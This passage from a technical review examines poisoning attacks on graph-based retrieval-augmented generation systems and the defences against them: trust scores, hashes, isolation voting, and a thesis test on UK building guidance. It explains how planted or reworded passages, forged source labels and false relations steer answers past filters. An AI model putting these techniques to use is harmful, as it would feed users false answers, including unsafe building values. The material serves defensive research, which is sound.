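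The NSA recommends digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions. A signed copy of the trade directory would prove that nobody without the publisher's key had altered it since the signing, but it wouldn't help if the false wording was already there. Wikipedia articles are harder to protect this way because anyone can edit them, and signing a snapshot doesn't show that the people who wrote it are trustworthy.

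Comparing successive versions of the graph could reveal changes that a reviewer of the text misses. After the edit to the newspaper story, Halvard Engineering loses its link to the bridge and a new firm appears with the same link. But if the system rebuilt the whole graph, ordinary variation would hide that change. The choice of model adds more variation. *VersionRAG* (2025) reports that Microsoft's method produced 11,231 to 13,236 entities and 24,538 to 39,438 relations for one collection, depending on which of three models did the extraction.

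An operator can avoid most of this variation by comparing the texts first and extracting again only from the passages that changed. The same model should extract from both the old and the new wording several times. If the link to the bridge appears in every extraction from the old passage and in none from the new one, the edit is responsible. Using a language model to compare the texts would bring the variation back. *VersionRAG* stores the differences between versions of a document as nodes in its graph, and it recorded 146 differences with one model and 85 with another.

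The table lists these checks alongside Wen and colleagues' results. The entries under "catches" and "misses" follow from how each check works.

| Check | Catches | Misses | F1 against the word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Unnatural wording | Fluent edits | 0.07 targeted, 0.04 universal |
| Language model as detector | Text that looks suspicious by itself | Plausible text | 0.13 targeted, 0.11 universal |
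| Similarity of meaning to the original | Large changes in meaning | Changes of a few words | 0.07 universal |
| Hash of a trusted copy | Any change since the copy | Edits made before the copy | No test |
| Version history | The wording and date of each change | Edits that reviewers take for routine | No test |
| Signed snapshot | Changes by anyone without the key | Edits made before the signing | No test |
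| Comparison of successive graphs | Links that appear or vanish | Changes smaller than the usual variation | No test |

The checks that failed all judge how the text reads or what it means, while the untested ones need an earlier copy or a publisher's key. The lack of tests matters less for hashes and signatures than it would for a detector, because in practice they are certain to register a change to a file. But nobody has measured here how much work it takes to review those changes. On a busy Wikipedia page, a reviewer might have to find a handful of harmful changes among hundreds of ordinary ones.

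In one test, *SlideChain* alters stored triples and compares their hashes with the registered ones. This check protects the graph's records after extraction, so it would miss an edit made to a document before extraction. Before indexing, He registered each official building regulation with its hash, but the attackers in that experiment added new documents rather than editing registered ones.

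## Weighting documents by the trust given to their source

An operator who collects documents from both newspapers and anonymous web pages can give each source a trust score and have the system favour statements from sources that score well. A hash can show that a newspaper story hasn't changed since the operator stored it, but not whether the newspaper is more reliable than an anonymous web page.

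Liang and colleagues tested the simplest form of source weighting against GRAGPoison, their attack on relations that many questions share. They gave each text a trustworthiness rating in an added sentence, with 5 out of 5 for clean sources and 3 for questionable ones. On MuSiQue, this lowered the attack's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%, while paraphrasing the question lowered it by only 1.5 points.

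This experiment tested feasibility, since the researchers had planted the false texts themselves and knew which sources to mark down. An operator would have to work that out. Even with this advantage, the system still answered nearly half of the attacked questions incorrectly, though it would probably have got some of those wrong without the attack. If it had been wrong on 30% of the questions before the attack, the labels would have cut the share of correct answers that the attack overturned from 85% to 22%.

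The test also does not show how the labels reached the model that wrote the answers. The extractor may have copied them into its descriptions, or the model may have read them in the original chunks that local search adds to the prompt. In the second case, global search would get little protection, because it uses only summaries.

### Spreading trust through a graph of documents

Nobody can rate millions of documents by hand. In *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li and Chen (2026) start from ratings of some documents and calculate scores for the rest. Their system, TrustPropRAG, defends ordinary text retrieval, though it uses a graph whose nodes are whole documents instead of entities.

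A supporting link joins two documents that come from the same source or that a small language model judges to agree. A conflicting link joins two that contradict each other. Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how confident the software is in it. The software then looks for the trust scores τ, also between 0 and 1, that make this total as small as possible:

Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(τᵢ − τⱼ)² over supporting pairs
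+ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² over conflicting pairs
+ λ Σ (τᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² over documents with feedback.

The first sum pulls the scores of agreeing documents together. The second is smallest when the scores of two conflicting documents add up to 1, so they can't both be highly trusted. The third pulls a document's score towards *y* = 0.9 if feedback marks it as reliable and towards 0.1 if unreliable. The constant λ sets the importance of feedback and was 1 in the experiments. Each document starts with a score from 0.3 to 0.7, which is higher the more its supporting links outweigh its conflicting ones.

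Suppose that A1, the newspaper story, names Halvard Engineering as the inspector of Tessel Bridge, and that two planted documents, P1 and P2, both name Ostrand Surveys. All links have a weight of 1. A1 has two conflicting links, a balance of −2. P1 and P2 each have one conflict and one support, a balance of 0. A1 therefore starts at 0.3 and the planted documents at 0.7. With these scores the total is already zero,

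(0.7 − 0.7)² + 2 × (0.3 + 0.7 − 1)² = 0,

so without feedback the software leaves them there. The table compares this with other cases.

| Documents | Feedback | Final trust scores |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and a second honest report against P1 | None | A1 0.7, second report 0.7, P1 0.3 |
| A1 against P1 and P2 | None | A1 0.3, P1 0.7, P2 0.7 |
| A1 against P1 and P2 | A1 marked reliable | A1 0.9, P1 0.1, P2 0.1 |
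| A1 against P1 and P2 | A1 and P1 both marked reliable | A1 0.6, P1 0.6, P2 0.5 |

Without feedback, the majority prevails even when it is dishonest. A single correct piece of feedback reverses that result, but a false one cancels most of the benefit.

When a user asks a question, TrustPropRAG ranks documents by 0.6 times trust plus 0.4 times relevance, and shows the model each document's trust score. Li and Chen tested it on 300 questions from each of three standard sets. They planted false documents made by PoisonedRAG's method for half the questions, and simulated feedback on 30% of the documents. On Natural Questions, with one of three retrievers, the correct answer appeared in 39% of responses without a defence, 48% with the best alternative defence and 59% with TrustPropRAG. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 3 to 11 percentage points across the sets and retrievers.

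The other defences had no feedback, so simpler uses of the same marks are a fairer comparison. On two of the sets, with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 31% without a defence and 36% when the system only promoted or excluded the marked documents. It rose to 44% when trust also spread between texts that agreed or conflicted, and to 49% with links between documents from the same source. The rise to 44% is encouraging because the links between texts were poor. On one of the two sets, only 65% of the conflict links were correct, and the software found 18% of the real conflicts.

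The final five points are less convincing. These two datasets don't record sources, so Li and Chen invented groups of documents to stand in for sources, and no group contained both true and false documents. A bad mark for one planted document therefore lowered the scores of other planted documents without lowering those of true ones. An edited newspaper story, however, would share its source with thousands of true stories and benefit from their good marks.

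The amount of feedback needed is another obstacle. The collections had only about 800 to 1,000 documents, and most of the benefit came once 10% of them had marks. In the original PoisonedRAG test, which had 2.7 million texts, 10% would be about 268,000. TrustPropRAG still helped when 40% of the marks were wrong, but those errors were random, whereas an attacker would put false marks on the planted documents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of public ratings for AI agents, flagged 96.3% of the ratings on one blockchain as the work of fake identities. On another, it flagged 92.6% of the ratings that claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence of any transaction.

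Conflicting links can also penalize honest sources. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, found that hospitals' handbooks for transplant patients give different answers to the same questions. If two such handbooks both deserve a score of 0.9, the formula adds a penalty of (0.9 + 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 when both receive it. On 100 questions with naturally conflicting web pages, TrustPropRAG scored 59%, only three questions ahead of the best alternative at 56%.

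### Combining the source with agreement and relevance

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, put a trust score between two other defences. It too protects text retrieval. A filter first screens each document for signs of poisoning. A scorer then ranks what remains, and finally three language models from different companies vote on the answer. The scorer computes

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance,

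and drops any document below 0.35. Provenance is 1.0 for a source on the operator's approved list, 0.5 for an unknown source and 0.1 for one tagged as poisoned. Consistency measures how many of a document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents. Relevance has the smallest weight because attackers write their texts to be relevant.

Against PoisonedRAG's original texts, the three stages cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%, counting only the attacker's chosen answer as a success. Nearly all of the reduction came from the first filter, which detected that each planted text repeated the user's question word for word. When Mohanty and colleagues removed the question and gave each text an ordinary title, all 500 planted texts passed the filter. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 85% of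 the time with the defence and 86% without it.

The trust score failed in this test even though every planted text was correctly labeled "poisoned". Texts written to support the same false claim share many words, which raises their consistency scores. On Natural Questions, planted texts began to score higher on consistency than genuine ones when they made up about 21% of the retrieved documents. The threshold was 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. Voting among the three models didn't help because they all read the same documents. When every retrieved text was planted, the models agreed almost completely and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

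An attacker who forges the label does even better. The experiments did not include this attack, but the formula gives the scores. Suppose a planted text has a consistency of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.9, and a genuine text from an unknown source has a consistency of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.7.

| Text | Source label | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Unknown | 0.54 |
| Planted | Tagged as poisoned | 0.51 |
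| Planted | Unknown | 0.69 |
| Planted | Forged as approved | 0.91 |

The genuine text ranks first only if the planted one is tagged, and an operator who could reliably tag planted texts could delete them instead. A planted text with a forged approval will also always stay in, because its provenance alone gives it 0.45, which is above the cutoff. Mohanty and colleagues designed this rule so that genuine documents from approved sources would not be removed.

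### What a trust score takes for granted

A score for the newspaper is useful only if the document comes from the newspaper. In the test by Liang and colleagues, the rating was a sentence in the text, which an attacker could also write. The best defense is to keep the label in a record that document authors can't change, as the test on building regulations did with a list of official documents. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested attacks on both source tags and records, using AI agents that could check a warning against an official record. When the warning was false, three models abandoned their tasks in 0%, 27% and 0% of cases with truthful source tags, and in 0%, 20% and 7% with forged ones. When the attacker changed the record, the rates were 100%, 93% and 93%. Agents that can check an official record can therefore resist forged tags, but the operator has to protect that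 record.

Authentication shows who published a document, but the operator still has to assume that a previously reliable source remains reliable. An attacker could publish accurate material for a year before adding a false claim, or edit a page on a trusted site. A trust score makes that edit more effective because the altered page is weighted by the site's good record. Reliability also varies by subject. A trade directory may list staff numbers accurately and still accept payment for favourable reviews.

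The most promising approach is to judge a source separately for each question. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes doing this for sources with a commercial or political interest. For each question and page, the system accepts the page, adds context about the publisher's interest, excludes the page, or sends it for review. The study tested the method on 200 real web addresses and 400 constructed cases, but did not measure whether it improved the answers.

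Scores that reward agreement also assume that the agreeing sources are independent, which an attacker can easily fake. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave a model ten passages, six of them planted and two containing the right answer. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions when the six planted passages were near-identical and 22.8% when their wording differed. It answered fewer than one in five questions correctly in either case, so varied wording mainly replaced refusals and other mistakes with the attacker's answer. A filter for overlapping words caught all the near-identical groups and none of the reworded ones. A filter based on meaning caught 98.6% of the reworded groups but also flagged 12.1% of genuine pairs of passages on the same topic.

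Database researchers had a reply to this objection long before RAG. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that sources that share false values are much more likely to depend on each other than sources that share true ones. Suppose two independent directories are each wrong about 10% of firms, and 20 wrong entries are equally likely for each firm. Both will be right 81% of the time, and they will make the same mistake only 0.05% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 / 20). Several shared mistakes therefore suggest copying. DEPEN, a method described in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), reduces the vote of any source it identifies as a copier.

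But the software has to estimate which values are false while it looks for copiers. If planted documents outnumber honest ones, it could accept Ostrand as the inspector and treat two newspapers that name Halvard as having copied the same mistake. A planted document may also contain only one false claim, which gives the method little to compare. *Data Fusion* (2015) assumes that each pair of sources copies independently of every other pair, which is untrue of six texts by one attacker. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the method fails when sources copy from a good source. Ten newspapers that reprint an accurate agency notice share no mistakes, so the method counts them as ten independent reports.

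The wording of the reports can't establish whether they share an origin either. In an experiment for *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), changing the written reasoning behind an estimate, while keeping the evidence and the estimate the same, reversed what the similarity of the reports implied about their common origin. Operators need outside information, such as who submitted each document and when. They can then count everything from one account or publisher as a single source, although an attacker with several accounts would still count as several sources.

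### How a score could survive merging

Merging repeated claims removes some of the advantage of repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 language models conflicting facts about invented people and places. The models generally preferred a government source to a social media user, but all of them switched to the social media version when it appeared twice, whether from two users or from one. When it appeared once under both users' names, the models stayed with the government. A graph that states each claim once and lists its sources could also limit the effect of repetition. LightRAG would limit it less, because it leaves an entity's first few descriptions unmerged.

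Merging also combines claims that should have different trust scores. Halvard's description draws on A1, B1 and K1, the planted notice that Halvard's licence had passed to another agency. Suppose their scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Giving the description the average score, 0.7, overstates the trustworthiness of the false licence claim. Using the highest score, 0.9, treats that claim as being as trustworthy as those from A1 and B1. Using the lowest, 0.3, casts doubt on the whole description, so an attacker could discredit any firm by mentioning it in an untrusted document.

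The score therefore has to stay with each statement. *GraphRAGProv* keeps identical triples from different passages as separate records. It doesn't assign trust scores, but an operator could add them to its formulas by taking the lowest score among the statements an answer needs together, and the highest among alternative routes to the same answer. Suppose P1, which names Ostrand as the bridge's inspector, scores 0.3, and the directory entries score 0.9. The two possible answers about the licensing agency would then score:

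- Northern Works Agency, from A1 and B1: min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9
- Coastal Roads Office, from P1 and B2: min(0.3, 0.9) = 0.3

The false answer gets a low score even though its last step comes from an accurate directory entry. Six planted copies of P1 would still score 0.3, because the rule takes the highest score instead of the sum. The drawback is that confirmation from independent sources doesn't raise a score either.

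Other systems do reward agreement. *ColGraphRAG* (2026) keeps the document identifiers for each relation but strengthens the relation when several records support it. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) adds 0.15 to a new triple's confidence if earlier triples support it and subtracts 0.3 if they contradict it. Suppose new triples start at 0.8 and a planted triple is already in the graph. A second planted triple that supports the first would rise to 0.95, while a true one that contradicts it would fall to 0.5. Experts also review that system's graph, and they would need to know that the confidence score doesn't include the reliability of the source.

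In Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, the model that writes the answer reads prose descriptions, so scores on individual triples would not be enough. An operator could merge only statements with similar trust scores, which would give Halvard one description from A1 and B1 and another from K1. Community summaries would need the same separation, or the two would be combined again when the summaries are written. Keeping separate descriptions would require more language model calls and more prompt space, and the answering model would still have to follow an instruction to prefer the trusted description.

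## Repairing or isolating poisoned evidence when a question is asked

Trust scores require the operator to know something about each document's source. Other defences examine the retrieved evidence itself before the system answers. Some try to find and remove the false parts. Others divide the evidence into groups, answer from each group separately and combine the answers, so that a few planted passages can't decide the result.

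### Retrieving a false triple and using it

A false triple does harm only if the system retrieves it and the model then uses it. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured these two steps separately. Its attacker adds triples directly to an existing graph made up of parts of Freebase, a large public database of facts. The attack involves no documents, so the results don't show how often a planted document would produce such a triple.

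For each question, GPT-4 proposed five plausible wrong answers, and a second model predicted which chains of relations a system might follow. For each wrong answer, the attack then inserted at most four triples to complete a chain leading to it, using only entities and relations already in the graph. Each question therefore had at most 20 false triples, in a part of the graph that averaged about 4,200 triples.

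The systems retrieved at least one false triple for over 90% of the attacked questions, but the models did not always use the false triples in their answers. On Complex WebQuestions, which consists mostly of multi-hop questions, the SubgraphRAG system gave a false answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved a false triple. When it gave any false answers, they usually made up much of its response.

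The table shows results (in percent) on WebQSP, a set of simpler questions, before and after the attack. RoG and GCR retrieve paths through the graph, and the other two systems retrieve small subgraphs.

| System | At least one correct answer | Exactly the correct set of answers | False answer ranked first, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 85.9 → 75.6 | 45.8 → 8.9 | 42.8 |
| GCR | 89.8 → 85.8 | 44.3 → 34.5 | 14.4 |
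| G-retriever | 72.4 → 67.4 | 31.9 → 25.9 | 15.0 |
| SubgraphRAG | 80.3 → 76.0 | 51.3 → 27.5 | 18.9 |

Zhao and colleagues infer from the second column that the attack corrupted about 81% of RoG's correct answers. But nearly half of these questions have several correct answers, and a single false entry spoils an otherwise correct list. The first column shows that RoG's output usually still included a correct answer. For example, when asked about a country's language, RoG listed Italian, German and French along with the correct answer, Spanish.

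Replacing the model that wrote RoG's answers made little difference. Six models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, lost 36% to 46% of their F1 scores when given the same poisoned evidence. The researchers conclude that models with better graph reasoning are more sensitive to poisoning. The evidence for this is thin, because Llama 2, which scored lowest when there was no attack, lost 44%, nearly as much as the 46% lost by the model trained specifically on graphs. All six models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

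### Checking each step of a question

If false triples nearly always reach the retrieved evidence, a defence can try to remove them before the model answers. HoG-GRAG, by Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026), does this for multi-hop questions. According to He's survey of defences, HoG-GRAG splits the question into ordered sub-questions, looks for inconsistencies at each step, and removes the entities and relations that appear compromised. The survey doesn't give success rates for it.

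The bridge example shows why the order matters. Suppose a planted document names Ostrand Surveys as the inspector of Tessel Bridge, and someone asks which agency licensed the firm that inspected the bridge. The first step is to find the firm. A check here can find the conflict, because the graph contains two inspectors, Halvard Engineering and Ostrand. The second step is to find the firm's licence. Ostrand's is genuine, so a check on this step alone would miss the attack.

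Finding the conflict doesn't show which firm to remove. If the software removes Halvard, it does what the attacker wanted. Removing the whole Ostrand entity would also delete true statements about its staff and licence, so removing only the relation between Ostrand and the bridge is safer.

Some attacks, such as an edit to the newspaper story or a false update with its own dates, may leave no conflict to find. He observes that defences of this type weigh sources against each other, and that none of those in the survey checks the graph's values against an authoritative outside table.

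Another approach is to train the answering model to cope with a damaged graph. *DMI-RAG*, a conference poster by Fei, Fei and colleagues, trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer answers based on clean graphs to answers based on corrupted ones, and to recognize damaged graph structure. When they then corrupted 30% of a graph's links by adding, deleting and altering them in equal parts, the share of HotpotQA answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, compared with a fall from 43.1% to 30.2% for the best alternative method.

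The training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 data-centre GPUs, and answers took 38% longer. An operator who uses a closed model through an online service couldn't train it this way. The poster reports that attackers who knew the defence failed to evade detection, but it gives no accuracy figures for those tests. The results from corrupting 30% of all links may also not carry over to the very different case of adding one well-chosen falsehood.

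### Answering from separate groups

Software must recognize false evidence to remove it. Isolation avoids this requirement by limiting how much any one passage can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as RobustRAG. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into non-overlapping groups, has a model answer the question from each group separately, and combines the answers.

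Suppose a system retrieves seven passages about who inspected Tessel Bridge, and two of them are planted and name Ostrand. An ordinary system would give the model all seven at once, and a persuasive planted passage could sway the whole answer. Isolation puts each passage in its own group, so each planted passage can affect only one vote.

| Answers from the five honest passages | Votes for Halvard | Votes for Ostrand, including two planted | Result |
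|---|---|---|---|
| All five name Halvard | 5 | 2 | Halvard |
| Four name Halvard, one mistakenly names Ostrand | 4 | 3 | Halvard |
| Three name Halvard, one mistakenly names Ostrand, one gives no answer | 3 | 3 | Tie |

If the attacker controls *k′* passages, the correct answer is certain to win when, among the honest passages alone,

votes for the correct answer − votes for the runner-up > *k′*.

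The left side of the condition is 5, 3 and 2 in the table's three rows, and *k′* is 2, so the condition fails only in the last row. Even mistakes and missing answers from unpoisoned passages reduce the protection.

The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. This is an advantage over filters, which researchers usually test against particular attacks. But checking the guarantee's condition requires knowing which passages were planted. Researchers know this in an evaluation, but an operator answering a live question doesn't, and so can't tell whether that answer is protected.

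Voting works directly for multiple-choice questions. For free-text answers, Xiang and colleagues extract keywords from each answer and keep those that appear in enough of the answers. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages.

The tests used 100 questions per set and ten passages per question, one of them planted. On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, Mistral 7B with keyword voting answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. It was guaranteed to answer at least 38% correctly whatever the planted passage contained. Under a PoisonedRAG attack, it answered 72% correctly and gave the attacker's answer in 15% of cases, compared with 80% without the defense. The guaranteed figure is much lower than 72% because it covers the worst possible passage, which a real attacker may not find.

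The guarantee disappears when half of the passages are planted, so voting could not have helped in the original PoisonedRAG experiments, where the attacker had written nearly all the retrieved texts. Isolation also made answering 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. Using groups of three passages instead of single passages removed a 7-point loss of clean accuracy seen in another version of the method, but it weakened the guarantee because there were fewer groups to outvote a corrupted one.

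### Later methods and their majorities

Keywords lose much of the information in a long answer, so *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answer from each document only to choose which documents to keep. A small language model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. The answering model then reads the chosen documents together.

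With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages from Natural Questions, this method answered 66.0% correctly without an attack, compared with 60.4% for RobustRAG. When the lowest-ranked passage contained hostile instructions, the scores were 65.4% and 59.4%. When the highest-ranked passage contained them, the lead shrank to two percentage points. On biographies, where keywords lose the most information, this method scored 80 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 61 for RobustRAG.

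The main theorem assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction checker rarely errs. Preferring higher-ranked documents also assumes that rank is hard to manipulate. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent two decades making their rankings hard to manipulate. Rankings within a graph have not had two decades of such work, and GRAGPoison manipulates them.

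*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of retrieved texts instead of single texts. It turns each combination into a vector and looks for the tightest cluster containing more than half of the vectors. On MS MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved texts planted, accuracy was 71% and the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

A majority of honest texts isn't enough here, because most combinations must contain no planted text at all. If *K* is the number of texts, *n* the size of each combination and ε the number of planted texts, the condition is

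C(*K* − ε, *n*) > ½ C(*K*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Ten texts form 45 pairs. With two planted texts, 28 pairs are clean, which is more than half. With three, only 21 are clean and the condition fails, although seven of the ten texts are still honest. The theorem also limits only how far an attacker can move the combined vector. It doesn't certify that the answer is correct.

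In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate language model, and remove documents whose effect differs from that of the majority. The answering model runs only once, which avoids the computation needed to generate many separate answers. Their proof requires that fewer than half of the documents be planted and that planted and honest documents differ clearly in their effects. In the introduction, they describe this difference as a trace that rewording can't erase, but in the theoretical section they don't claim that every false document leaves one. The method stayed effective in tests against attackers who knew its procedure but had no access to the separate model.

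### Questions that no single passage answers

Isolation suits questions that each passage can answer alone, the only kind Xiang and colleagues tested. For multi-hop questions, separating the passages can help the attacker. Suppose the question is which agency licensed the bridge's inspector. A model that reads only the newspaper story or only the trade directory should return "I don't know", so a planted passage that states the whole false answer would produce the only answer to count.

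RobustRAG's keyword filter wouldn't stop it. For short answers, a keyword must appear in at least

min(0.2*n*, 3)

answers, where *n* is the number of groups that gave an answer at all. The threshold falls with *n* so that the filter doesn't remove everything when few passages are useful. If only the planted passage gives an answer, the threshold is 0.2, and its keywords pass with a count of one. ReliabilityRAG has a similar difficulty in the version its researchers tested, because it discards documents that yield "I don't know" before it looks for contradictions.

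Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a multi-hop question into simpler ones and voting on each, which would combine isolation with steps like those in HoG-GRAG. The guarantee would then have to hold at every step. If 38% of single steps had a guarantee and the steps were independent, only about 14% of two-step questions would have one.

### One document in every group

RobustRAG's guarantee also depends on each passage appearing in only one group, so that *k′* planted passages can corrupt at most *k′* groups. A graph's merged descriptions break this condition, because one passage can then affect several groups.

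K1, the planted notice, claims that the Coastal Roads Office has licensed Halvard since 2023, and the graph includes this claim in its merged description of Halvard. If an operator divides the evidence about Halvard into five groups, and each includes the description because each concerns Halvard, all five answers may name the Coastal Roads Office. K1 can then have five votes instead of the one it would have had as a separate passage, and the unanimous result looks like strong confirmation.

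Putting the description in only one group doesn't fully solve this. K1 may also have altered relation descriptions and the summary of Halvard's community, and these could enter other groups. K1's links can also change which evidence the system retrieves. In ordinary retrieval, one planted passage can displace at most one genuine passage, but a planted document that adds six relations to a graph could displace several.

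This argument is based on how the systems work, and none of the studies above tested it. Fei and colleagues included RobustRAG in their comparison, where its exact-match score fell from 41.7% to 28.9%. But they corrupted links in a ready-made graph that had no descriptions merged from documents, and they don't explain in the poster how they divided the graph into groups.

The nearest measurement comes from He's experiment with LightRAG. A filter withheld the text chunks of a legitimate amendment that wasn't on the list of approved documents. The amendment's wording still reached the model through entity and relation descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases where this could be measured. Once a document's wording is in the graph, therefore, separating or removing its chunks doesn't contain its influence.

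### What would restore the guarantee

The most direct repair is to divide the documents into *m* groups, build a separate graph from each group, and answer the question once from each graph, counting each answer as one vote. A planted document can then affect only one graph and one vote, however much it changes the descriptions, rankings or communities inside that graph. Keeping all of a publisher's documents in the same group would also prevent the publisher from gaining votes by submitting more documents.

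The cost is that facts in different groups can no longer be joined. If the assignment is random, the two documents needed for a two-step answer fall in the same group with probability 1/*m*. For an answer that needs *h* documents, the probability is

(1/*m*)^(*h* − 1).

With five groups, the chance that all the documents needed for an answer land in the same group is 20% for two documents and 4% for three. Most of the graphs could not answer the question about the bridge inspector's licence unless many documents repeated the same facts. Using separate graphs would be less of a problem for questions about a collection's main themes, since each fifth of a thousand news articles probably covers most of them.

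An operator who needs multi-hop answers could instead keep one graph but store each source's statement separately, as *GraphRAGProv* does. *ShadowMerge* similarly recommends that systems track the provenance of each relation in agents' shared memories and the authority of whoever wrote it. With the statements kept separate, the system could vote one step at a time, first counting the documents that name each inspector and settling on Halvard, then counting the documents that name each licensing agency. It would also have to limit how many pieces of retrieved evidence can come from one document.

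This keeps the path intact, but it protects only facts that several independent documents report, because a fact needs at least two genuine sources to outvote one planted document. The newspaper story is the only source for the inspection of Tessel Bridge, so one planted document produces a tie. The system then needs something other than votes, such as a trust score, to break it.

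## A controlled test on building regulations

Most of the attacks and defences described so far were tested on different systems, with different documents and definitions of success, so their results are hard to compare. A master's thesis by He, completed in November 2026, tested four attacks and three defences on a single LightRAG system that answers questions about UK building guidance. The hypotheses and statistical tests were registered on 4 October, before the first attack, which left little room to pick favourable comparisons afterwards.

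Building guidance suits such an experiment because it states values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and it is easy to check whether an answer gives a particular value. The government also amends the guidance from time to time, so a new document that changes a value looks normal.

### One index and 150 questions

The system indexed a merged edition of the Approved Documents (the government's guidance on meeting the building regulations) and an official manual to the regulations. LightRAG split them into 850 chunks and used deepseek-v4-flash to extract a graph of 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. The same model wrote the answers.

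Of the 150 questions, 120 ask for numbers and 93 concern life safety. One asks how wide escape stairs must be in three situations, and the correct answer is 1,000 mm, 1,100 mm and 800 mm. He chose a false value for each question and put every question to the system three times. An answer counted as a successful attack only if it met three conditions at once:

success = (no required value appears) × (the attacker's value appears) × (the system did not refuse),

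where each factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate is the average over all answers to attacked questions. For the registered tests, the attack had to succeed in at least two of a question's three answers.

Under this strict definition, an answer that gives two of the three stair widths correctly but replaces the third with the attacker's value counts as partly correct, not as a successful attack, although someone could build an unsafe stair from it. The strictness keeps ordinary mistakes from inflating the rate. On the unpoisoned index, none of 450 answers met the definition.

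### Two attacks with equal numbers of passages

The text attack followed PoisonedRAG. Each planted passage combined the target question with a paragraph that looked like an official provision and stated the false value. The graph attack adapted GRAGPoison, which falsifies relations that several questions share. Each passage used an entity that appears in different parts of the guidance, such as hot water, to make a false claim about where a rule applies. These passages did not contain the question. Both attacks planted five passages per targeted question and targeted half of the questions at a time.

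The registered prediction was that the graph attack would succeed more often. It succeeded less often.

| Result | Text attack | Graph attack |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attacked successfully, out of 150 | 33 | 22 |
| Questions on which only this attack succeeded | 20 | 9 |
| Answers that lacked every required value | 61% | 51% |
| Relations in the graph that came only from planted passages | 7,186 | 6,416 |

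The graph attack could not be built for seven questions, which count as failures in the first row. Without those questions, the text attack still succeeds more often, by 31 to 22.

These results contradict the prediction, but they don't establish that the text attack is stronger. If the two attacks were equally strong, the text attack would win by 20 to 9 or more about 3% of the time. To allow for seven registered tests, the thesis required this probability to be below about 0.7%.

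LightRAG extracts entities and relations from every document, so the text attack also poisoned the graph, and it did so with more relations than the graph attack, as the table's last row shows. The experiment therefore compares two ways of writing a planted passage rather than poisoned chunks with a poisoned graph.

The text attack's average success rate rose with the number of planted passages per question, from 13% with one to 16% with three and 24% with five. Even a single planted passage appeared among the cited references in every answer, so retrieval did not limit the attack. Adding passages instead increased the planted share of the cited references, from about 22% with one passage to about 42% with five.

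Official references made up most of the retrieved texts throughout the test. This probably explains much of the difference from the original PoisonedRAG experiment, where the attacker had written nearly all the retrieved texts. Of the 150 questions, 93 never received the attacker's answer, even with five planted passages, while 19 received it every time.

A further test replaced graph-based search with plain vector search on one of the poisoned indexes, and the system answered 53 of the 75 attacked questions (71%) correctly. With graph-based search on the same index, 60% of the answers lacked every required value, so at most 40% can have been correct. The thesis doesn't conclude that the graph made the attack worse, because the vector test asked each question only once and the two runs weren't fully matched. Still, a gap of at least 30 points is hard to attribute to the difference in repetition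 alone. The gap is in the opposite direction from the experiments in which graph-based retrieval resisted PoisonedRAG better than vector retrieval did.

### Why the results differ from earlier ones

Liang and colleagues found that GRAGPoison succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG against a graph, and both attacks succeeded far more often in their study than in this test. Much of that gap comes from scoring. In the run later used to test the defences, the graph attack targeted 72 questions and the system gave 216 answers, of which 34 (15.7%) met the strict definition of success. Liang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, and by that measure the rate would be 57.9%, because 125 answers were not fully correct. Some of those 125 would have been wrong without an attack, since the system also missed about one in ten of the questions that were not attacked.

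Scoring doesn't explain the reversed order of the two attacks, because the text attack also removed the correct values more often. Changes to the graph attack are a more likely reason. GRAGPoison plants narratives that present the false relation as more recent than the true one, and in the original ablation this was their most influential part. The version in this experiment left it out, since claims of recency were reserved for a separate attack, so it was probably weaker than the original.

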